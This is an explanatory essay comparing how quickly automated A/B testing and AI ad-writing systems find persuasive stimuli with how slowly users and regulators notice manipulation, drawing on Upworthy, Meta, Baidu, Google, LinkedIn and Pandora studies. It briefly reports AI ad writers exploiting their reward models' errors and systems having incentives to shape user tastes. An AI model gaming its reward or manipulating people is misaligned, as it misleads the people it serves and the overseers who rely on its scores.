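# Machine search speed and the human ability to notice manipulation

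## Why machines and people learn at different speeds

Companies that run websites, apps and chatbots routinely experiment on their users. Their software shows different users different headlines, buttons or replies, records how they respond, and keeps whichever version brings more clicks, purchases or approval. Each round can take hours or days, and the next starts from the winning version. Users also learn to distrust certain offers, ignore certain advertisements and warn each other about certain tricks. But each user learns mostly from a few personal encounters, and the managers and regulators who could stop a harmful practice may hear of it only after it has run for months or years.

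This difference in speed raises a worry about manipulation. A system could find a way to bypass people's judgement, and then a better one, before anybody has recognised the first. Whether that happens depends on how fast machines and people learn and on what counts as manipulation.

### Manipulation and persuasion

Persuasion, broadly defined, is any attempt to change a belief or an action by communication. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning through deception, pressure or an exploited bias. A doctor who shows a patient trial results is persuading without manipulating, but a shop that posts a false "only two left" notice is manipulating its customers. The notice is a stimulus, meaning something shown to a person, such as a headline, a screen, an advertisement or a chatbot reply, and it might look just like an honest one.

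*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion, distinguished by the deliberate subversion of honesty, transparency and autonomy. The word "deliberate" is hard to apply when software makes the choice. An automated test can keep the false stock notice because it sold more shoes, without any deliberation and perhaps without any employee wanting to deceive anyone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) had such cases in mind in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They describe manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and find that each is hard to measure in some respect.

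A system has an incentive to change a person if the change would raise the system's reward in training. To look for such incentives, researchers draw a diagram that links the system's decisions to its reward through the relevant facts about the world. If a path from decision to reward runs through the user's future tastes, the system has an incentive to shape those tastes. The usual example is a video recommender trained on total watch time. A system with such an incentive may still lack the data or the capacity to act on it.

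Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition separates a systematic pattern from a one-off accident, and it implies nothing about whether the system is conscious. There is no agreed test for intent, but a promising approach is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether its behaviour adapts to keep its influence.

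Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The obvious way to measure it is to ask, but the question itself invites a yes, and people can be wrong about how a system works. Harm means, roughly, that the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. The difficulty is in the "otherwise". People's tastes and politics drift without any recommender, and nobody has a neutral way to say which drift is the natural one. (Developers who test for manipulation separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome, which helps a little.)

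The false stock notice shows clear signs of manipulation on only two of the four axes. The incentive is clear because the company measures sales, and the customer does not know that the notice is false. Intent may be absent, and the test did not measure harm.

Researchers disagree about how important covertness is to manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) makes it central and describes manipulation as covert optimisation for an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. Carroll and colleagues also think covertness is probably required, because a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. On that view, influence stops being manipulation once the person notices it. The wider definition, which includes pressure, still covers a customer who sees that a cancellation screen is designed to make them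 feel guilty and gives in anyway. This definition suits a study of noticing better because it leaves open whether noticing helps.

Many of the experiments that people cite on AI manipulation measure only persuasion. An experimenter who records opinions before and after a conversation learns how far they moved, but not whether the conversation engaged the person's reasoning or bypassed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, discusses manipulation alongside other persuasion because the two are so hard to distinguish. Click counts have the same limitation, but they are still relevant. A search that counts only sign-ups gives a clearer explanation and a false deadline the same score if they produce the same number of sign-ups, so a company that can quickly find the first can probably find the second quickly too.

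### Three clocks and four premises

Three lengths of time matter. Search time is how long a system takes to find and adopt a stimulus that works better than the last. Noticing time is how long exposed people take to recognise an influence or change their response to it. Correction time is how long someone with the authority to stop a practice takes to stop it.

Suppose that a company's software adopts a new cancellation screen after a one-week test, that customers begin to see through it after three months, and that a regulator's order arrives after two years. The software then has time for about a dozen further rounds before customers catch on to the first screen, and for about a hundred before the order. The numbers are invented, and the real ones could look quite different. The case for worry needs four premises:

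1. Systems search fast.
2. Effective manipulative stimuli exist to be found.
3. People notice more slowly than the system changes.
4. Overseers are slower too.

Any of these premises could be false while the others hold. If the second is false, a fast search only gives people better products. Some evidence supports the second premise, though. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender companies have had to add explicit rules to rank clickbait and angry posts lower, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that their systems had learned to favour such material. If the third is false, people learn to resist each trick about as fast as it appears. If only the fourth is false, individuals remain exposed but someone intervenes on their behalf. The first premise is the easiest to check with arithmetic.

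### How a test finds the better version

The basic tool is the A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares what they do. Since chance alone decides who sees which version, a difference in behaviour too large to be noise must come from the versions. The changes tested can be tiny. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes a test at Microsoft's Bing search engine that added a few links to each advertisement. The change was worth tens of millions of dollars a year, though someone looking at the two layouts side by side might not notice it.

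How many people does such a test need? There is a rule of thumb:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of people who see each version, σ² is the variance of the outcome, and δ is the smallest difference the experimenter wants to detect. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) shows where the 16 comes from. The difference between two group averages has a standard error (its typical random variation) of σ√(2/n). To hold false alarms to 5%, the experimenter disregards any observed difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. A real difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold to be detected four times out of five, so δ must be 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives 15.68σ²/δ², which practitioners round up to 16σ²/δ².

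If 5% of a page's visitors sign up, the variance of that yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p) = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A relative lift of 5% would raise the rate to 5.25%, so δ is 0.0025, and the formula gives 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0025² = 121,600 people per version. A site with a million visitors a day would reach that number for both versions in under six hours.

| Relative lift | New sign-up rate | People per version | Time at a million visitors a day |
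|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 7,600 | 22 minutes |
| 5% | 5.25% | 121,600 | 5 hours 50 minutes |
| 1% | 5.05% | 3,040,000 | 6 days |

The number of people needed to detect a lift of δ is proportional to 1/δ², so a lift one fifth the size needs twenty-five times as many people. Strong stimuli can therefore be found with very few people. If tricks tend to work better than honest improvements, which is an open question, they will also tend to be found first.

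Real search times are longer than those in the table. Kohavi and Longbotham advise experimenters to run every test for at least a week, to cover a full weekly cycle, and then for several more weeks. If people may be responding to novelty, the test should run long enough to measure the effect that remains after the novelty wears off. A company that follows this advice has a search time of weeks, but no company is required to follow it.

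Most ideas that companies test fail. The success rates that Kohavi and colleagues collected range from 8% at Airbnb's search team to 33% at Microsoft. The larger companies make up for this by starting more than 100 new treatments every business day. If one idea in ten helps, which is the rate given for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and the tests catch 80% of those, then 100 treatments yield eight real improvements. About two of the 90 useless ideas also pass by luck. The company therefore adopts around ten changes from each day's new tests, and roughly a fifth of them do nothing.

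Some companies replace the fixed split with a bandit algorithm, named after a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, pays best while spending money to play them. The program keeps a running estimate of how well each version does and how uncertain that estimate is, and it shifts traffic to the better version while the test runs. In a common variant called Thompson sampling, the program draws a plausible success rate for every version each time a visitor arrives, then shows the version with the highest draw. Versions with poor records are shown less and less often, so fewer people see them. The program can test dozens of versions at once, and no employee has to decide when the test is over.

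Kohavi and Longbotham warn that changing the traffic split partway through a test exposes it to Simpson's paradox, in which one version does better in every period but worse overall. Suppose a site gets 100,000 visitors on Friday and another 100,000 on Saturday, when people are less likely to sign up. Version B has a higher sign-up rate than A on both days, 5.5% to 5% on Friday and 2.2% to 2% on Saturday. If B gets a tenth of the traffic on Friday and half on Saturday, its overall rate is 2.75% against 3.93% for A, because a larger share of its visitors came on Saturday. Designers can correct for this by comparing versions only within the same day.

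### Why one person cannot run the same test

A single visitor might want to know whether the new screen makes her sign up for things she would otherwise have declined. If she has only her own record of sign-ups to go on, she needs the same 243,200 encounters as the company, which would take about 666 years at one a day.

With a realistic number of encounters, such as five with each version, the same approximation gives her a 2.6% chance of detecting the lift. She would have a 2.5% chance of "detecting" one even if the two screens were identical. Kohavi and colleagues analyze a published test that was nearly as weak, with about 80 users per version and a 3% chance of detecting a 10% lift. They add that when the chance of detection is this low, a statistically significant result points in the wrong direction almost half the time.

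An individual user cannot collect the data needed to detect the change. Testing software normally keeps each user in the same group on every visit, so she sees only one version and has nothing to compare it with. A rise in the sign-up rate from 5% to 5.25% also means just one extra sign-up among 400 visitors, so nearly everyone who saw the new screen experienced nothing they could have noticed. The effect is visible almost only in the company's totals.

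*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) presents an economic model of this difference between pooled and individual learning. A platform offers a user one product at a time, and each product is either good or bad. Some of the bad ones are "glossy", meaning that they produce no bad news for a while. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, and after that bad news arrives at a rate γ. A user who keeps buying a glossy bad product therefore takes 1/ρ + 1/γ units of time, on average, to find out that it is bad, compared with 1/γ for a plain bad product. Each day without bad news makes her more confident that the product is good. She knows that some bad products are glossy and accounts for this when she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. But she does not realise that the platform has watched many people like her and knows from the start which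 products will look glossy to her.

Whether this knowledge hurts her depends on how long gloss lasts. If it fades quickly, the platform does better by steering her to good products, and she gains from the data. If it fades slowly, the platform profits by selling her glossy bad products, and she loses. If it fades slowly enough, a longer catalogue makes her even worse off, because it gives the platform more glossy products to choose from.

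So the same data can help or harm users, depending largely on how long they take to notice manipulation. This result is theoretical, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure ρ for any real product. It also depends heavily on the user not drawing conclusions from what the platform offers her. They note that if she did, she could treat an offer of anything other than the product she already rates highest as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could then make no use of its knowledge. The model may also be too optimistic, because it gives each product a single gloss that cannot be renewed once it wears off. A system that keeps generating new stimuli might replace the gloss as fast as it fades, in which case learning quickly about any single stimulus would protect people less than the model implies.

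### What people have instead of statistics

The statistical argument is flawed, however, because people mostly detect tricks by recognising their purpose rather than estimating their effects. A shopper who reloads a page and sees the "offer ends in ten minutes" clock start again from ten can tell from that one observation that the clock is there to rush her. She doesn't need to know whether it raised her chance of buying by a quarter of a percentage point.

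She is drawing on what marketing psychologists call persuasion knowledge. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about the goals and tactics of those who try to persuade them, and proposed a model of how people build up this knowledge and use it to cope with persuasion. The central idea is that when people identify a feature of a message as a tactic, they stop treating it as information about the product and start treating it as information about the seller. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant listing with no hygiene grade. Readers who have thought about why a business might leave the grade out take the gap for concealment, while readers without that knowledge take it for an oversight or a glitch.

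People can learn this way very quickly, and they can share what they learn. They learn from parents, friends and newspapers as well as from their own mistakes, and one article about fake countdown clocks can keep many readers from being fooled by them. In this respect, the contrast between a system that learns from millions and a person who learns alone is overstated.

But people can only use persuasion knowledge they already have. According to Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, this knowledge grows with age and exposure to marketing, which suggests that a new tactic meets little resistance at first. The knowledge may also transfer poorly between media. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* argues that the same decision may call up different knowledge in a conversation than on a website. Much of what A/B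 tests find is not recognisable as a tactic, such as the Bing layout, which added a few links. Recognising tactics on sight therefore works well against crude tricks but badly against a long series of small adjustments that each look like ordinary design.

People have another defence that requires no understanding, called habituation. Their response to a repeated stimulus weakens, and not simply because their senses or muscles are tired. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) describes this as learning to ignore what is irrelevant. The standard features listed in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* include a response that falls towards a stable low level, and falls faster when the stimulus is more frequent. Habituation is presumably part of why people stop looking at a flashing banner. Researchers have measured how long this kind of learning takes with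 search advertisements.

The other standard features of habituation are less reassuring. The response at least partly recovers if the stimulus goes away for a while. Habituation is also sometimes specific to the place where it happened, so the same stimulus can work again elsewhere. A company that stops showing its banners for a while, redraws them or moves them to a new screen might get much of the original response back without intending to, simply because it chose the fresh version that did better in its tests.

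### Noticing, resisting and ignoring

Research on resistance does not support treating "catching on" as one process with one speed, because people can notice manipulation without being able to resist it. Someone can see through a sales pitch, for example, and still buy the product. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Doublet and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 406 people about manipulative designs in online services. Most knew that such designs could influence them, but knowing did not equip them to resist. These findings come from people's own reports rather than records of their behaviour, and people may misjudge themselves in either direction.

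Fransen and colleagues class ignoring advertisements as avoidance, the most passive way of dealing with persuasion, and distinguish it from contesting, in which a person argues with the message, its source or its tactics. Someone who has stopped noticing banner ads may not have recognised any manipulation, and she will miss the honest ads too. A message's failure to change minds does not show that people resisted it, because it may just have been a bad message. Fransen and colleagues reserve the term "motivated resistance" for cases in which people deliberately try to keep their attitude or behaviour unchanged.

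The definition of noticing time includes both recognising a tactic and responding to it differently, but either can happen without the other. Researchers can use surveys to find out when people began to recognise a tactic and click logs to find out when they stopped responding, but people may have stopped because of habituation, distrust or boredom. To find out whether recognition itself protects anyone, researchers have to compare the behaviour of people who have recognised the tactic with that of similar people who have not, and few companies have a commercial reason to do this.

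## Headlines and advertisements tested on clicks

Of the three clocks, search time is the easiest to measure, because companies keep records of their tests. The largest public collection comes from Upworthy, an American publisher founded in 2012 that repackaged stories and videos from the web and relied on readers to share them. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) covers all 32,487 headline tests the company ran between 24 January 2013 and 30 April 2015. The tests included 150,817 versions and about 538 million viewers, counted as browser sessions.

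### How Upworthy tested a headline

An Upworthy writer would find something promising and write several headlines for it, often with a choice of pictures. Each combination of headline and picture was a "package", and a typical test compared four or five. The website's software showed each visitor one package at random, as a link on another article's page, and counted the clicks. Editors watched the totals on a dashboard and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. They then published one package across the site, usually the leader, or wrote new packages and tested again.

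The site ran 32,487 tests in 827 days, or about 39 a day. The tests had no fixed length, but former engineers told Matias and colleagues that the site ran only one at a time. If that is right, the average test lasted at most 37 minutes.

This speed made Upworthy's tests less accurate. The average package had about 3,600 viewers, of whom 1.5% clicked. By the sample-size rule given earlier, a test that small can reliably detect only a lift of 54% or more, so many of the winners must have been lucky. Their recorded margins also overstate how much the headlines increased clicks, because in a small test only an exaggerated result looks good enough to act on. Kohavi and colleagues call this the winner's curse. The dashboard's "significance" score can't have helped much, because it compared a package with those in earlier tests on the same pages, and the engineers kept changing the formula.

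The software also had a fault. For about six months, a cache probably served many visitors the same package instead of a random one. The Upworthy Research Archive's *About the Archive* page reports that the fault affected 22% of tests but did not materially change the findings of six peer-reviewed studies that had used the data.

Even when the test is noisy, an editor who publishes the leader of five packages will get more clicks on average than one who picks at random, if the packages differ at all. Upworthy's editors could do this dozens of times a day.

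Two research teams that pooled their work on the archive found that negative words in a headline raised clicks and positive words lowered them. Upworthy replied that the changes were quite modest, that ten-year-old data have little bearing on today's media, and that a negative word does not make a headline negative. If single words have modest effects, then much of a headline's success probably depends on the particular story, and an editor has to run a new test for each one. *The Language That Drives Engagement* looked for more general rules by analyzing thousands of Upworthy tests for cognitive, emotional and grammatical cues that writers could use to attract clicks. Such rules shorten a search because a company can apply what it learns from one headline to the next.

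By the end of 2013, Facebook users were sharing Upworthy's articles more often than those of all mainstream American media combined, and other publishers were copying its style. Co-founder Peter Koechley apologised in March 2015 for having "kind of" broken the internet. Facebook changed its ranking system in 2016 to show people fewer such headlines. It is debatable whether the style was manipulative, but if it needed correcting, the correction took about three years from the first archived tests, whereas a single test took well under an hour.

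### Training a writer on past clicks

People wrote every Upworthy headline, and each test result applied to one article. Meta has partly removed both limits. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' text. Meta trained it on records of what people had clicked.

The training began with Meta's advertising records. Meta already let advertisers submit several hand-written texts for the same advertisement and used software to find which did best. The records therefore contained many pairs of advertisements with the same picture and target audience but different text. The team kept texts with at least 2,000 views, built about 7 million pairs, and marked the text with the higher click rate in each pair as the better one.

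They then trained a reward model, a program that predicts how people will react to an output. It gives each text a score r, and the scores of two texts determine the predicted chance that A gets a higher click rate than B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's score rises further above the other. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the 7 million known results as well as possible. On pairs left out of the training, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

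In the third step, the language model wrote advertisements, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. Chatbot developers use much the same method with people's ratings in place of clicks. The team subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the original model and another for length, because the advertisements tended to get longer. Even with these penalties, the scores kept rising after the text started to become repetitive or irrelevant, because training had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The team therefore chose a version of the model from before the decline, using a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data.

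The live test ran for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024. Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an older model that imitated a curated set of advertisements, and the advertisers created about 640,000 variations in total. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from less than 1% to about 13%, based on the published standard error. A ten-week total also cannot show whether people lost interest in the new texts as they got used to them.

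Some of the extra clicks may have come from having more texts to choose from rather than from better wording, because advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations and Meta's delivery system favours whichever variation performs best. The test also compared AdLlama with another AI model, not with a human copywriter.

Meta's search was slower than Upworthy's, with one round of learning from old records followed by ten weeks of testing. But an Upworthy test improved only one article, while a single training run changed the suggestions for every advertiser using AdLlama. The reward model was wrong 43% of the time, yet it still produced a writer that measurably raised clicks, because small advantages add up over hundreds of thousands of texts. Jiang and colleagues propose feeding the results of AI-written advertisements back into training, which would let the system follow trends and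 try formats that no advertiser had used.

### How often a test finds anything

The main objection to a limitless search is that most ideas fail. The success rates of 8% to 33% given earlier come from companies with skilled staff who believed in what they were testing. Even at Microsoft, which had the highest rate, about half of the failed ideas did harm and the rest made no measurable difference (Kohavi and Dmitriev, 2016). Optimizely, which sells testing software, reports that about 12% of tests win and that the median company runs 34 tests a year, which would give it about four wins.

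The wins are usually small too. Bing's many experiments together tended to raise its revenue by a low single-digit percentage each month. Kohavi, commenting on his paper with Deng and Vermeer, says that lifts above 5% are rare. By that standard, AdLlama's 6.7% lift is large, and a publisher who thinks a new headline has doubled its clicks should probably repeat the test.

More tests also bring diminishing returns, at least if the effects of ideas follow a bell curve. The best of 10 ideas will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A company that goes from 100 ideas to 1,000 tests ten times as many but gains less than one standard deviation. If advertising works like this, a machine that can write a million slogans has little advantage over one that can write a thousand.

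Azevedo and colleagues found a different pattern in Bing's experiments. According to their abstract, quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, the distribution of effects had "extremely fat tails", meaning that a few ideas were worth far more than the rest. If the share of ideas with an effect larger than x is proportional to 1/x^α, the effect of the best of n ideas grows roughly as n^(1/α). With α = 2, chosen only for illustration, the best effect becomes about three times as large when there are ten times as many ideas.

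If the tails are fat, so that most of the gains come from rare large successes, a company does better to test many ideas on small samples than a few on large ones, because even a small test can reveal a large success. Upworthy's hasty editors may therefore have been closer to the right strategy than textbook advice would suggest. But Azevedo and colleagues studied changes to a search engine, and the tails for advertising text could be thinner.

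### When another version costs almost nothing

The low success rate matters less as ideas become easier to produce. A copywriter whose ideas succeed one time in ten has to be paid for all ten, whereas a language model can produce ten more in seconds. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta on the assumption that writing is now easy and that the scarce resource is people to test the texts on.

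Their system starts from a text written by a person. A language model writes five alternatives, and a ranking model trained on past A/B tests puts them in order. The language model then works out from the ranking what the better ones have in common and writes five more. The system runs this process many times in parallel and passes the top text from each run to human reviewers. The texts they approve go into a live test that shifts traffic towards the leaders by Thompson sampling. Meta used the system in three campaigns:

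| Campaign | People | AI texts | Human texts | Lead of best AI text over best human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First email | 5.1 million | 40 | 10 | 45.1% |
| Push notification | 2.7 million | 10 | 3 | 46.7% |
| Second email | 2.1 million | 25 | 7 | 36.2% |

These leads are far above the usual 5% ceiling, though they compare whole texts with each other and, in the first campaign, count only whether people opened the email. They don't establish that the model writes better than people, because it also had many more attempts. In the first campaign, the six best texts all came from the AI, but that would happen about a quarter of the time even if the AI and human texts were equally good, because there were four times as many AI texts. Eight of the ten best came from the AI, which matches its 80% share of the fifty texts. For the speed of search, it hardly matters whether the gain came from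 better writing or more attempts, since the model makes extra attempts easy to produce.

Prediction could not replace the live test, however. In the first campaign, the text that the ranking model placed highest finished 43rd out of 50, and none of its top ten beat the best human text, though its top thirty included five of the six texts that did. One round of revision clearly improved the texts, as scored by a separate model trained on other experiments, but a second and third round lost part of the gain. As with AdLlama, the system's texts were scoring higher with its own predictor while getting worse at the real task.

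Every search of this kind still has to test its texts on real people, but it may not need many of them. Lee and colleagues simulated smaller tests using the results of the first campaign. With the thirty top-ranked AI texts and the ten human ones, about 10,000 views, equal to 0.2% of the people who received the email, were enough to find, with high probability, a text that beat the best human one. This would be harder for small advertisers with few past tests to train on and for companies whose customers take months to decide.

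Advertising companies are now automating the rest of the process. In June, Meta gave selected advertisers a tool that identifies which of their advertisements are doing well, generates new ones based on them and tests those in turn (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). Hale (2026), in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, reports that advertisers will only need to supply context and guidance. Amazon Ads (2026) has announced display advertisements that software generates and adjusts to the placement, the device and what the shopper seems to want.

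Meta and Amazon both describe their systems as working in "real time", a slogan that can't be converted into a search time. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese search company Baidu that has written descriptions for its search advertisements since late May 2026 and serves more than 140,000 advertisers. Baidu gives a more definite figure than Meta or Amazon, updating the model that predicts clicks every day with fresh data. This daily update doesn't apply to the model that writes the text, so it shows how quickly the feedback arrives rather than how often people see something new.

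Automation of this kind could also make tricks harder to notice. Thousands of readers saw the same Upworthy headlines, so rivals could copy the style and critics could complain about it. If each shopper sees a different advertisement, shoppers have less to compare.

### What a click shows

A click shows that a person wanted to see what came next. Like the sign-ups discussed earlier, it does not show whether an honest message or a trick persuaded them. Upworthy's archive does not record whether readers finished the article or felt cheated by it. Meta's teams would have preferred to count purchases, but purchases are rarer and so give a noisier signal. Lee and colleagues do not report purchases.

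Baidu's system gives some idea of how much click counts can leave out. Its reward combines the predicted click rate with language models' yes-or-no judgements of whether the description contains knowledge relevant to the user's search and whether the advertiser's own page supports the description's claims. When a draft fails, the writing model receives an explanation and tries again. Wei and colleagues compared this with Baidu's best previous system, which used the same rewards but wrote each description in a single attempt. The score for faithfulness to the advertiser's page rose from 0.726 to 0.872 out of 1, while the predicted click rate rose only from 12.3% to 12.4%.

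An engineer who looked only at clicks would have seen almost no difference between the two systems, although the older one made many more claims that the advertiser's page did not support. Unsupported claims are deceptive if people believe them, so the systems differed in manipulation as well as quality. The result is mildly encouraging, because Baidu lost almost no predicted clicks by using the more honest system. That counts against the suspicion that tricks generally outperform honest text, although the clicks were predicted rather than real and the evidence comes from one company's search advertisements.

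A system will reliably find the honest version only if someone measures honesty as well as clicks. AdLlama's training rewarded predicted clicks and penalised length and drift from the original model, but included no separate check on whether the text was true. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, but they also stood to gain from the clicks.

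## How fast users learn to ignore search advertisements

If advertisements attract clicks but disappoint the people who click, people should learn to click less. Google researchers have measured this learning. They call a fall in users' willingness to click on search advertisements "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness". Both develop slowly, while Google keeps changing other things about the page. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* explains how Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang separated them from the effects of those other changes.

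### Comparing two groups that see the same thing

Suppose Google shows extra advertisements to a random group of users for three months. The different page will immediately make their click rate differ from everyone else's, and it may also change their habits over time. An ordinary A/B test measures the two effects together.

Running the test for longer gives habits time to change, but it doesn't isolate the learned effect. The gap between the groups also drifts with the season and with other updates to the advertising system, and the learned effect is often so small that this drift hides it. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for these other changes with a statistical model.

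Google instead shows both groups the same page for a while after the three months end. Any difference that remains between the groups must then come from what they saw earlier. Engineers call a comparison of identically treated groups an A/A test and normally use it to look for faults in their software. Google also runs one before the experiment to check that the groups start out alike.

This "post-period" gives no results until the treatment has ended. To follow the learning as it happens, the team added a group that the software redraws every day from a large pool of cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a browser. Users in this daily group see the extra advertisements for one day and then almost always go back to the ordinary page. On any given day, both groups see the same page, but only the fixed group has been seeing it for weeks.

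Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, a paper from Microsoft, set out the algebra behind this design. In slightly simplified form, the average click rates on day t are:

fixed group = α + β_t + τ + δ_t

daily group = α + β_t + τ

Here α is the usual click rate, β_t is the effect of that particular day, τ is the immediate effect of the new page, and δ_t is the effect of what users have learned. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves δ_t. In a made-up example, if the daily group clicks on 4% of advertisements and the fixed group on 3.6%, the fixed group has learned to click a tenth less often.

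Sadeghi and colleagues at Microsoft, which typically runs more than 1,000 experiments a month, object that this design needs special software and a very large pool of users, so companies reserve it for the few experiments in which they already suspect learning. They propose using ordinary A/B tests and measuring how the gap between the two groups changes from one period to the next. This method needs no special software and detects learning with fewer users, but it assumes that the immediate effect stays constant, which Google's researchers were unwilling to assume. Sadeghi and colleagues reply that seasonal changes large enough to spoil the estimate are rare in practice. Both teams could be right about their own products, because a seasonal change that hardly matters next to a large learned effect could hide a small one.

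### The shape of the learning curve

Google's team followed users through ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve fitted reasonably well:

L(t) = L∞ × (1 − e^(−kt))

L(t) is the change after time t, L∞ is the change that users eventually reach, and k is the learning rate. The half-life, the time users take to get halfway to L∞, is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. The ten curves had different values of L∞ but roughly the same k. Worse advertisements therefore drove users further away in the end, but users took about as long to get halfway there as with milder changes.

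The half-life determines how much of the learning a test of a given length can pick up:

| Half-life | After 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 3 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 29% | 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 month | 15% | 28% | 88% | over 99% |
| 3 months | 5% | 10% | 50% | 94% |

Google's studies usually ran for about three months. The curves were levelling off, so the half-life was probably well under three months. Even with a half-life of one month, a one-week test would miss 85% of what users eventually learn.

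The curves describe a population and give little information about any one person. If every user who hasn't yet caught on has the same small chance of doing so each day, the average follows a smooth exponential curve even though each user changes abruptly. The curves also don't show that anyone noticed anything. The click data would look the same whether a user decided that Google's advertisements are useless or her eyes stopped going to that part of the page.

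In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that whether users became more or less likely to click on search advertisements depended on the quality of the advertisements they had already seen or clicked. They measured quality by how relevant the advertisement was and how good the page it linked to was. Search advertisements change with almost every search, yet users applied what they had learned from old ones to new ones. They seem to have been learning about Google's advertisements as a class, which new wording alone would not undo. A system that constantly produces new stimuli would therefore not necessarily keep people from learning. This kind of learning also means that honest advertisers lose clicks because of other people's bad advertisements.

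The team could measure quality within days, so they built a model that predicts from a short test how users will have changed months later. They had very little data for it, because each long study supplied a single data point. The model worked for a fairly large class of changes to the advertising system, but changes to the interface were much harder to model. That is a serious gap for the study of manipulation, because a guilt-inducing cancellation screen or a hidden "decline" button is an interface change.

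### Longer experiments at LinkedIn and Pandora

LinkedIn copied Google's design to study advertisements in its news feed. The feed normally showed six items between advertisements, and Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied this number from three to nine in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*. About a million members saw each fixed setting. About 50 million others usually saw the normal feed but had a 0.42% chance of getting a different setting. Because members log in, LinkedIn could track accounts rather than cookies, which people delete.

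After three months, members who saw more advertisements had learned to click on them less, and members who saw fewer had learned to click more. These changes were much smaller than the immediate effect of changing the gap, but most were still growing, so three months was too short to show their final size.

How fast users learned also seemed to depend on how often they visited. Among daily users, the effect on clicks was large from the start and then stayed flat, while members who had not visited for a month started with a much smaller effect and gradually caught up. Yan and colleagues conclude that active members learn fast. This would fit what is known of habituation, which sets in sooner when a stimulus is more frequent. It would also mean that the time people take to notice depends more on the number of encounters than on the number of days. But the comparison was with members on the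 normal feed, so it mixes learning with the immediate effect. The flat effect could also mean that daily users reacted at once and learned little afterwards.

The slowest learning on record was among listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service that interrupts its music with audio advertisements. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners that lasted 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups of about 1.8 million each got three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two advertisements per break. Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser for every slot, and it changed the schedule only in its mobile app, so the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5 advertisements an hour, compared with 3.6 for the control group.

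By the last month, the group with the most advertisements was listening 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest was listening 1.8% more. A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02% in the first month and 0.07% by the end, so a test of a month or two could have understated the true sensitivity by a factor of three. The effect kept growing for a year and mostly settled after 12 to 15 months. If "settled" means that 95% of the final effect had appeared, and the curve has the same shape as Google's, the half-life is about three months.

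Only 18% of the lost listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people who used it on fewer days or stopped altogether. Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners need time to perceive a subtle change and that habits are slow to shift. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so the year that Pandora's listeners took to respond is an upper limit on how long they needed to notice the change. A listener may have been annoyed in the first week but stopped listening only in the tenth month.

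A second Pandora experiment, on more than seven million users over 18 months, gives some support to this reading. In *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, as it had in the first experiment, but the effect on paid, ad-free subscriptions took less than six months. People who deliberately paid to escape advertisements had presumably noticed them.

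### When users learn within days

People can also learn much faster. An experiment on the homepage of Microsoft's MSN replaced a button for the webmail site Outlook.com with one that opened the computer's Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the whole page rose by 4.7%. A company that adopted whatever raised clicks would have kept the new button.

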